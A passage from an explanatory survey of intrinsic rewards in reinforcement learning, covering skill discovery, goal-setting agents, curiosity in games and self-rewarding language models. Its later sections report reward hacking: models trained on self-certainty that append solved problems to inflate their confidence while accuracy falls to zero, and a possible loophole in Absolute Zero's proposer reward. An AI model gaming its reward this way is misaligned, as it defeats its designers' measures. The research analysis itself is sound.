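Once the discriminator can identify a skill with certainty, the skill earns the full reward of 1.79, whether it moves the agent across the room or tilts its head by one degree. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that slight differences between skills were enough to earn the reward and relied on the random actions to push skills further apart, but this often failed. According to *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), methods based on mutual information are usually biased towards static skills, which explore little and may be of little use for later tasks.

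*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up, while DIAYN's discriminator uses every state along the way. DIAYN therefore discourages two skills from sharing states, even if two useful routes lead to the same door. However, Eysenbach and colleagues found that skills would share a hallway if they could separate in the room beyond it.

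METRA, which Seohong Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, rewards distance instead. An encoder φ turns each state into a point, and each skill z is a direction. As *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) sets out, the agent earns reward for moving its point in that direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

METRA also requires that a single step never move the point by more than 1. The rewards over an episode add up to the net movement along z, so the agent can earn a large total only by reaching states that are many steps away. If z has length 1, the agent earns at most 2 for a head tilt that takes two steps, but up to 200 for reaching a place 200 steps away. The designer doesn't have to specify which differences matter, because METRA measures distance in time steps. Agents trained with METRA have also learned to move simulated bodies using only camera images.

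A reward for net movement gives a total of zero to a repetitive motion that returns to its starting pose, however complicated the motion is, as *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) notes. The paper therefore returns to DIAYN and uses reference motions to guide which skills DIAYN learns. Other fixes also need guidance. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to change particular features of the environment with few side effects on the rest, so somebody or something must first divide the environment into features.

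*Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) objects to step 1 of the DIAYN procedure because drawing every skill equally often ignores how well the policy already performs each one. Other researchers question whether an agent should learn skills before it has a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* describes an agent, Wayfarer, that learns its skills while pursuing the game's reward. Its choices in the game affect which skills it discovers, and the new skills change what it can choose next. This may produce more useful skills, but they are no longer independent of the task.

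### Agents that set their own goals

A DIAYN skill is only a number until training gives it a behaviour. An autotelic agent starts from the other end, by choosing something to achieve. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, took the name from the Greek words for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair. One part is a compact description of the goal, which the policy receives as an input, and the other is a function that scores how well the agent has achieved it. The agent then repeats a loop:

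1. It proposes a goal, such as moving a ball one metre to the right.
2. It attempts the goal for a limited time, using the best behaviour it knows.
3. It scores the result with the goal's own function, and that score serves as the reward.
4. It improves its policy and updates its estimate of how well it can achieve this goal.
5. It chooses the next goal, often the one on which its success is changing fastest.

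Step 5 applies learning progress to competence instead of prediction. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, developed a general framework for such agents, known as IMGEP. They illustrate it with a wheeled robot that can push a ball. If the robot wants to move the ball by a vector g and actually moves it by d, its score is

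R(g, d) = exp(−‖g − d‖²)

Suppose the robot aims to push the ball one metre to the right but pushes it one metre to the left. The squared distance between the goal and the result is 4, so the score is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. But the robot can compare the same result with any other goal, and for "one metre to the left" the score is 1. It has therefore learned from the failed attempt how to achieve another goal, without having to move again.

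Goals also help the robot avoid wasting effort. If it varied its motor commands at random, most of its movements would never touch the ball. A robot that varies its best attempt so far will touch the ball far more often. It may still choose an impossible goal, such as moving the ball 100 metres inside a 10-metre square. But its success at that goal never improves, so a robot that chooses goals by learning progress gradually stops choosing it.

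Forestier and colleagues used the framework on a humanoid robot, which learned to use one object as a tool to move another, with no particular target set in advance. They found that practising several kinds of goals could teach a complex skill more efficiently than practising that skill alone, because the robot could build on simpler skills. The program could run on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, inexpensive computer. The engineers had supplied the types of goal and the formulas for scoring them, so the robot chose only which goals to practise.

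If an agent really could write its own reward, it might pick goals it had already achieved and collect the reward for ever. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes choosing goals by expected prediction error:

U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would get from pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. If the estimate is 0.2 and the true value is 0.7, the goal is worth 0.5, and its worth falls to zero as the estimate improves. A goal that the agent already knows is easy is worth nothing. An agent could preserve its pleasant surprises by learning more slowly, so Gershman suggests also giving some weight to V, which penalizes slow learning. The agent must also predict which goals will surprise it, which is difficult when there are many goals.

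### Predicting progress on 25,000 goals

An agent that practises 25,000 goals equally often over 500,000 episodes attempts each goal about 20 times, which is too few to tell whether it is improving. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a language model that estimates progress on a goal from experience with similar goals.

Their agent is a small language model that acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a particular set of objects. About 80 percent of the goals are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion if there is no water for the plants it would need along the way. Only 0.1 percent of the goals, or about 25, are possible and involve growing a carnivore.

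MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's probability of success, C(g), on any goal g. It also keeps earlier versions of this predictor, and measures progress as the difference:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The agent measures its progress on a goal as the size of the change in its predicted success, whether up or down. During training, the share of goals it chooses at random falls from 100 to 20 percent, and it chooses the rest in proportion to progress. If predicted success rises from 0.30 to 0.45, progress is 0.15. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.70, progress is 0.20, so the agent also returns to goals that it is forgetting. Because the predictor gives similar estimates for similar goals, success at growing one animal raises the estimate for others that the agent has never tried.

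Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways to choose goals, training an agent eight times with each method. One method chose goals at random, and another kept a separate record of success for each goal. MAGELLAN reached 90 percent success in every category, but neither of these did. The third method measured progress on groups of goals that the researchers had defined by hand, and it learned faster than MAGELLAN. It had a large advantage because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could quickly learn to ignore.

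MAGELLAN's predicted success rates on goals held back from training were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the hand-made groups and 0.53 for separate records. Its average error rose to 0.30 for carnivores, the rarest category. In another test, the researchers replaced every goal partway through training. MAGELLAN kept up with the hand-made groups when the agent was already making progress on some kind of goal, but was slower to find new opportunities when the agent was making no progress.

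MAGELLAN removes the need to sort goals by hand, which had been a major obstacle to using learning progress in large goal spaces. Pretraining alone did not provide this sorting. The language model's internal representation showed no clear grouping of the goals before training in Little-Zoo, and keeping the model fixed gave poor results. The designers still wrote the instructions and the test for success. Little-Zoo is also a small world without randomness, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

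## How agents behave when intrinsic reward is all they have

An agent with no extrinsic reward has no assigned task to be measured against, so researchers need other ways to judge whether its behaviour is sensible. They have used game scores, the variety of the agent's movements, comparisons with people and animals, and how quickly the agent later learns a task.

### Playing video games without the score

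In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues tested agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two physics simulations and two mazes. In the games and simulations, the agent's only reward was its prediction error. The researchers recorded game scores but did not train the agent on them.

Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm, because that signal can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An agent that gets 1 point for every step it survives will score well, since it has to keep the ball in play. To avoid giving the curious agent a similar incentive, they let its return continue past "game over", as they did for the novelty reward in RND.

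The agent with ICM's inverse-model features outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and the agent with random features did so in 70 percent. Some scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score. In *Breakout*, the curious agent collected points as a by-product, because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict.

An agent can beat random play and still play badly, however. In about 12 of the 48 games, the better version of the agent did not beat even random play. Burda and colleagues give *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as examples of games where curiosity did worse than random action, either because the score had little to do with exploring or because the agent explored poorly.

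In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Pathak and colleagues' earlier agent, with much the same kind of reward, had never got past a pit in the first level. The later agent used a different learning algorithm and trained about 100 times longer. It did better when it played 2,048 copies of the game at once than when it played 128.

The physics simulations were harder to judge. An agent with one paddle learned to strike two balls, and the researchers counted the bounces. A four-legged "ant" developed a movement like walking, but the evidence for this is mainly a video, because the ant's standard score measures distance along a track and a curious ant can go in any direction.

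In ordinary *Pong*, a program with a fixed strategy controls the second paddle, so a curious agent's skill might come partly from playing that opponent. Burda and colleagues put curious agents on both sides and had them share part of their network. Since a point for one side is a loss for the other, the researchers measured the length of each game instead of the score. The rallies grew longer until they reached a limit in the Atari emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the paddles.

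### Why a curious agent avoids dying

These agents can seem to want to survive because death usually sends the player back to the start of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. Suppose new scenes late in the game earn a reward of 1 per step, the opening earns 0.1, and getting back takes 200 steps. Ignoring discounting, dying reduces the agent's total reward by about 200 × 0.9 = 180, although its reward formula has no term for death.

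For this agent, as Burda and colleagues put it, death is just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The incentive to avoid death would disappear in a game that built a new random map after every death, and would be weak for an agent that had already learned to predict everything it could reach.

Game design also helps explain the high scores. Designers usually reward progress with new scenery and harder challenges, and they send players who fail back to places they know. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is why curiosity agrees so well with the score in many games, so their 75 percent figure partly reflects how people design games. Outside games, mistakes can be more surprising than success. Dropping a plate, for example, has a less predictable result than putting it away.

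### A virtual infant and its caregiver

Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, tested whether curiosity could lead to social behaviour. They put a simulated infant in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. The infant could turn, move and rotate its arms. The caregiver watched the infant until the infant pointed at something, which meant facing it with one arm straight out for five time steps. Pointing at the caregiver started a game of hide-and-seek. Pointing at one ball made the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the other made the caregiver throw it around the room.

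The researchers trained infants with five intrinsic rewards and compared them with one that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each infant started a game, averaged over three runs of 20 million steps.

| Reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (RND) | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
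| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Learning progress, compared with the model a fixed number of steps ago | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Learning progress, compared with an average of past models | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The infant with the prediction-error reward started many games but spent most of its time in the rolling game, hitting the ball back and forth between its arms. Its model never learned to predict these collisions well, so the reward stayed high. The collisions had the same effect as the television in the maze, even though the room had no random display.

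Infants using one version of learning progress started fewer games than infants acting at random, even though learning progress should protect an agent from this trap. Infants using the other version started about as many games as those acting at random, but their models predicted other infants' experiences well. The number of games an infant starts is therefore an incomplete measure of what it learned.

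The designers also made social behaviour easy to discover. Random movements alone triggered hide-and-seek in 30 percent of episodes. The infant received the position and speed of every visible object as numbers, so it didn't have to recognise a ball or a person. The balls moved only when the infant or the caregiver moved them, which made the caregiver the best source of new events. In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded. Infants with attentive caregivers learned to predict the balls and the caregiver better in scenes with a lot of interaction, and only slightly worse in scenes with little.

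Curiosity did not make agents prefer each other in the simpler environment of *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), where two agents moved around a ring. Each agent felt the same signal when it crossed the other agent, a "shadow" that followed the other agent at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. Both agents felt a signal at once only when they met each other. The curiosity reward was highest when a confident prediction failed. Rewards for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced, did make the agents prefer each other. Curiosity seems to draw an agent to a partner when the partner produces the most interesting events, as the caregiver did in Doyle and colleagues' room.

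### The maximum occupancy principle

A curiosity reward usually fades as the agent learns. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose one that does not. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to keep as many future paths of actions and states in use as possible. When it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it receives

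r = −α ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy picks the action, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the outcome, and α and β are weights. On average, the first term measures the variety of the agent's choices and the second the variety of their results.

With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that chooses evenly among nine moves earns ln 9 ≈ 2.20 per step. A dead agent has only one option, staying dead, so it earns ln 1 = 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving freely forever is worth about 220, so the agent avoids death without a separate reward for survival.

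The same formula explains why the agent is sometimes predictable. If β = 0 and each action has a certain result, the best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ exp(γV(s′) / α)

When every move leads to an equally good state, the agent chooses at random. When it is starving and only one move leads to food, that move has a far higher value than the others, so the agent takes it almost every time.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in four connected rooms, each with some food in a corner. The agent lost one unit of energy per step and died at zero. It visited all four rooms over time and went straight to food when its energy was low. Another agent, rewarded for food and sometimes acting at random, survived equally long but spent most of its time near one food source. A random walker starved before it had explored much.

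In a second world, a "mouse" with this reward lured a cat around an obstacle and then reached the food behind it. This mouse circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90 percent of the time. In a third test, the agent moved a cart with a pole on top and swung the pole from side to side, whereas an agent rewarded for staying alive kept the pole nearly upright. A simulated four-legged body learned to walk, jump and spin.

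Two other methods without a task reward produced much less varied behaviour. An agent that sought empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. One that minimised expected free energy, as in active inference, also settled into a predictable routine.

The greater variety is unsurprising, because the formula directly rewards it. The survival-like behaviour is more interesting, but it depends on conditions the researchers set. They gave the agent an energy supply and food, and made death a state with only one action. In the grid worlds, they also gave the agent the exact probability of each outcome. Only the four-legged agent had to learn its policy from experience, and its designers still defined falling or jumping too high as death.

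The first term also counts actions with different names as distinct, even if they have the same effect. Ten buttons with identical effects would add as much variety as ten useful ones, so the designer's list of actions influences which states the agent seeks out.

The second term brings back the noisy TV problem. When one of the four rooms moved the agent at random, a positive β could attract the agent there. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time in that room because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. In another test, the agent could open a fence for a pet that moved at random. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly always with β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the formula rewards the pet's unpredictable movements and would reward a random display too.

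*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to a POMDP by making the agent's beliefs part of its state. The agent switches between seeking food and exploring, depending on its energy and its beliefs about the world.

### People and agents in the same game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people in Crafter, a small game similar to *Minecraft*. Players collect materials, build tools, eat, sleep and fight, and the game records certain steps as achievements. After every death, the player starts again on a new random map.

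The study analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes. They saw a short video about the controls but received no goal or score. The researchers trained agents with two intrinsic rewards for a million steps each. NovelD uses RND to reward moving from familiar to unfamiliar situations, and APT rewards distance from other states. A third agent received points for achievements and staying healthy.

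Adults beat both intrinsically motivated agents on all five measures of exploration, including the share of the map visited and the number of achievements. The agent with the achievement reward beat both of those agents on most measures and matched adults in average achievements per life. The agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach a similar level.

These comparisons favour both the people and the achievement agent. Four of the five measures depend on achievements, which the achievement agent was trained on. More than half the adults and three-quarters of the children had played *Minecraft*, so many already knew that wood and stone make tools. The agents received the names of nearby objects, so they did not have to learn to recognise them visually, but they were not told what objects such as trees were for.

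Lidayan and colleagues also checked which intrinsic rewards people's behaviour would have earned. People who visited more varied states and had more empowerment tended to get more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements, possibly because trying every action in every situation yields a lot of information even when most actions do nothing. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggest rewarding variety first and empowerment later.

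This doesn't show that people were seeking empowerment, because the study added up empowerment over all the states a player had seen and treated untried actions as giving little control. Players who get further will therefore tend to have higher totals, whatever their motive.

APT was supposed to increase the variety of states the agent visited, but by the researchers' measure it achieved less variety than either of the other trained agents, including the one rewarded for achievements. Its reward was based on the distance between states in its own learned features, while the researchers counted states by what the player faced and carried.

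Some children talked to themselves as they played. Among the ten who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals in a larger share of their remarks got more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea behind autotelic agents, that setting goals helps exploration.

### Twenty intrinsic rewards in a simulated fly

Kutscher and colleagues' fruit fly study compares agents with an animal that has no knowledge of games. In an earlier experiment, Brezovec and colleagues recorded nine flies walking on a ball in the dark, with their heads fixed in place. Activity in one small brain region predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. These predictions were 66.5 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

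Kutscher and colleagues trained a simulated fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and then put it on a virtual ball. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. The designers based the steps and the grooming on recordings of real flies, so the agents had to learn when to use each movement but not how to walk.

Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. Kutscher and colleagues judged DIAYN the best match to the real flies overall. The table compares DIAYN with the flies and with NGU, the agent with a memory for each episode.

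| | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from recent movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| NGU | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

Kutscher and colleagues emphasise the ratio, on which DIAYN matches the flies, but NGU is closer to the flies on both of the separate accuracies. DIAYN's network also receives the number of its current skill as an input, so if one skill favours left turns, the network's internal activity may predict those turns without anything like the fly's preparation.

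The variation between individuals is better evidence for DIAYN. Some real flies turn mostly left and others mostly right, and DIAYN's nine test runs covered more of this range than the other methods. Each run used a single skill, which makes differences between runs more likely. But an untrained DIAYN network and another skill-learning method also used one skill per run and varied much less, so DIAYN's training must have produced most of the variation.

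### Does practice without reward help with later tasks?

Training an agent without a task may help it learn new tasks faster later. To test this, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*), which has 12 tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a robot arm. Each agent practises for 2 million steps with an intrinsic reward and then trains for 100,000 steps on a task. A score of 100 percent means that the agent performs as well as one trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

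The best of the eight methods reached 40 to 70 percent. When the agents received the body's position and movement directly, an untrained network given the same 100,000 steps did about as well as most of the methods. Practice helped more when agents learned from images, probably because it taught them to extract useful information. Methods based on skills, such as DIAYN, did worse on average than those based on curiosity or variety.

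More practice did not reliably help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance on the later task stayed flat or got worse as practice increased. Laskin and colleagues consider this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

Later work keeps more of what the agent learns than the practised policy that *URLB* passed on. The method in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) also passes on a world model, which the agent can use to practise on simulated experience. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards with this general approach. After a million steps of exploration with direct information about the body, many agents matched the average performance, across 25 control tasks, of an agent trained on the task reward.

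The agents did less well in Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, where they saw only images. After 5 million steps, the best method performed 51 percent as well as an agent trained on the achievement reward. Many methods based on variety or competence had beaten random exploration on the control tasks but gave no benefit here. Curiosity did best overall, although DIAYN had matched the flies' behavior most closely, so the reward that makes an agent behave most like an animal may prepare it poorly for a task.

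Keller and colleagues call these results "zero-shot" because the agents never explored in order to earn the task reward. A separate network learned to predict that reward from the agent's experience, and a new policy then trained on those predictions inside the world model. A designer can therefore postpone writing the task reward, but must still supply it before the agent can do the task. In Craftax, training the new policy for longer inside a fixed world model improved its initial performance but made it adapt less well to further experience.

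Some results for competence are positive. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) reports that practice with an empowerment reward speeds up learning on various later tasks. Mantiuk and colleagues found that adding information gain to empowerment, or multiplying the two, generally prepared agents for new grid worlds at least as well as either reward alone. Their novelty agent encountered the least variety during practice. Its world model kept changing how it represented familiar places, so the agent could earn novelty rewards without going anywhere new.

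Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, offer a possible reason why long practice can fail. Many intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns, so it may discover many places but end up with a policy that stays in only a few. Their method, ROVER, trains the final policy to spread its visits. In a small world with a list of separate states, it minimises

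J = Σₛ d(s)²

where d(s) is again the share of time spent in state s, but with later steps counting for less. Equal time in four rooms gives 0.25, while spending 97 percent of it in one room gives about 0.94. In simple navigation tasks with sparse reward, ROVER covered the space more evenly than standard methods and gave the agent a better start on the later task. With images it spreads visits over learned features, so two rooms that look alike to the encoder count as nearly the same place.

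## Intrinsic rewards in language models

A large language model can serve as the policy in reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, meaning a word or part of a word. In the standard training for reasoning, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and the learning algorithm makes the successful answers more probable. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group:

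Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A model trained this way may stop exploring. Each update favours answers that the model could already produce, so its entropy falls and its attempts become more alike. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Once all its attempts follow the same method, the model has little chance of finding a better one.

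### A bonus for improbable answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried count-based novelty. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted how often each cell came up. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could hardly tell one line of reasoning from another. They then used the model's surprise at its own answer:

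B = −(1/T) Σ ln π(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)

Here q is the problem, oₜ is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. B is about 0.11 if the model gave every token in an answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gave each one 0.5.

Nonsense is also improbable, so Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the reward r for correctness:

r_total = r + ω · min(|r| / κ, αB)

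The designer chooses the weights ω and α and the limit κ. With ω = α = 1, κ = 2, and rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the two answers above would get 1.11 and 1.5 if both were correct, and −0.89 and −0.5 if both were wrong. Unusual correct answers therefore get the highest reward and confident mistakes the lowest. A plain entropy bonus cannot make this distinction, because it depends on the model's probabilities at each step and not on the token it picks.

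Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using four sets of competition mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 48.2 percent with GRPO alone and 50.6 percent with the bonus. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent.

The result depended on how ω changed during training. A constant ω gave 48.2 percent, no better than training without the bonus. Lowering it steadily gave 48.7 percent, and keeping it high before switching it off abruptly gave 50.6 percent. The designer still supplies the correct answers and also has to choose a schedule for the bonus.

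A second version used disagreement among several estimates of an answer's value, like the ensembles described earlier. With 16 estimates, average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.6 percent, but with two it barely changed. The disagreement shrank during training, as a count-based bonus would.

Dai and colleagues also noticed that, early in ordinary GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. This difference gradually disappeared as ordinary training continued, but it persisted in training with the bonus. A model's confidence can thus stop indicating whether its answers are correct, even when the reward comes from checked answers.

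### Confidence as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the checked answers and rewarded confidence itself. Their method, Intuitor, keeps GRPO but replaces the reward for correctness with a quantity called self-certainty:

u = −(1 / (T · |V|)) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(|V| · pₜ(j))

V is the model's vocabulary, |V| is its size, and pₜ(j) is the probability the model gives to token j at position t. Self-certainty is zero if all tokens are equally probable, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer of them. In a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 90 and 10 percent give a self-certainty of 0.51, and probabilities of 99 and 1 percent give 1.61, regardless of which token is correct.

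Rewarding a language model for confidence is nearly the opposite of rewarding curiosity, and resembles Oudeyer and Kaplan's reversed formula, which rewards accurate predictions. It can still improve the model's answers because pretrained models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar problems, so their more confident answers are more often correct.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing them the solutions. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on two mathematics tests and two programming tests. In the third row, the reward was agreement with the most common answer in the group.

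| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models trained with Intuitor did almost as well in mathematics as those trained with GRPO, and better in programming, which neither group had been trained on. Zhao, Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because self-certainty is calculated over the whole text, not just the final answer. The Intuitor models often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code.

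The smaller model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent. But the model had at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the improvement must have come from learning to respond in the right form.

### Confident wrong answers

Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that their method failed when a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence while the trained model continued to change. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to add an already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model measured its own confidence, so they concluded that updating the scorer prevents this exploitation.

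Later studies found that updating the scorer is not enough. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with self-certainty and two related rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. A Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, however, kept improving. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

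Zhang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, all three rewards reduce the model's entropy. Training on them therefore speeds up the loss of variety that CDE was designed to prevent. As entropy fell, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning. A little more certainty can keep a model from wandering off the problem, though too much may make it less able to correct a mistake.

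In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between updates 30 and 80, while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43 percent to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also ended at zero.

In one example, the model had to list the divisors of a number. It worked out that 284 / 2 = 142, left 142 off the list, and then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. The average self-certainty of this answer was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the answer the model had given at its most accurate stage.

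GRPO makes this failure more likely because it compares answers only with one another. When a checker marks all eight answers in a group wrong, GRPO reinforces none of them. Under Intuitor, the answer the model is most confident in still gets a positive score, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

Lu and colleagues propose a stricter test of confidence, called SIF:

1. The program sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and takes ten groups of tokens spread along this ranking.
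2. It compares every pair of answers to the same problem. One answer beats another if its average certainty is higher in at least eight of the ten groups.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
4. The program leaves out answers that are too short to compare, and skips a problem if all the remaining answers earn the same reward.

A few extremely certain tokens are no longer enough to earn the reward for an otherwise uncertain answer. The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. The SIF results come from the model at the end of training, and the Intuitor results come from the version that did best on separate validation problems.

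| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best version | SIF, final version | GRPO with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF even beat training on known answers for both Qwen models. Between the middle and the end of training, the share of correct answers in a batch still fell from 75 to 71 percent with SIF, compared with a fall from 69 to 25 percent with Intuitor.

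The method still cannot detect an error that the model makes confidently from beginning to end, because such an answer would win in all ten groups. Lu and colleagues also lacked the hardware to test larger models, so it is unknown whether confidence would remain a useful guide for longer in a more capable model.

### Problems the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model invent its own practice problems, with the same model acting as proposer and solver. Each problem involves a computer program p, an input i and the resulting output o. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

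A code executor, which is software that runs the proposed program, checks each problem before the model tries to solve it. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. The solver then makes several attempts, and the executor checks them. If s is the share of successful attempts, the proposer receives

r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

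If the solver attempts a problem eight times, the reward for that problem is 0.875 when one attempt is correct, 0.5 when four are correct, and zero when all or none are. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver sometimes gets right, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

The formula uses the solver's current success rate as a substitute for learning progress, whereas MAGELLAN measures the change in predicted success. The proposer could therefore be rewarded for problems that teach the solver nothing. For example, a program could do a calculation too complicated for the solver to follow and then print "yes" or "no". The solver would guess correctly about half the time, so the proposer would keep earning about 0.5 for new problems of this kind. The check for consistent results excludes truly random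 programs, but it would not exclude this one.

The researchers gave the model one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged. They trained several models and tested them on programming and mathematics problems written by people.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2% | 50.4% |
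| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1% | 53.3% |

The best earlier 7B model had scored 48.6 percent after training on 57,000 problems collected by people. Most of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent although it had practised only on programs. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than a version trained on human-written mathematics problems, which reached 20.5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B also occasionally wrote reasoning that concerned Zhao, Wu and colleagues enough that they called for safety training.

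Absolute Zero needs no collection of problems, but it still needs an outside check. The executor runs the program, and the solver loses its reward if it predicted the wrong output, however confident it was. Intuitor has no such check. Absolute Zero also depends on people, who chose its three types of problem and wrote the rules for a valid one. The approach is much harder to apply where no program can check the answer, as in writing a good essay.

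### How much of the improvement is new?

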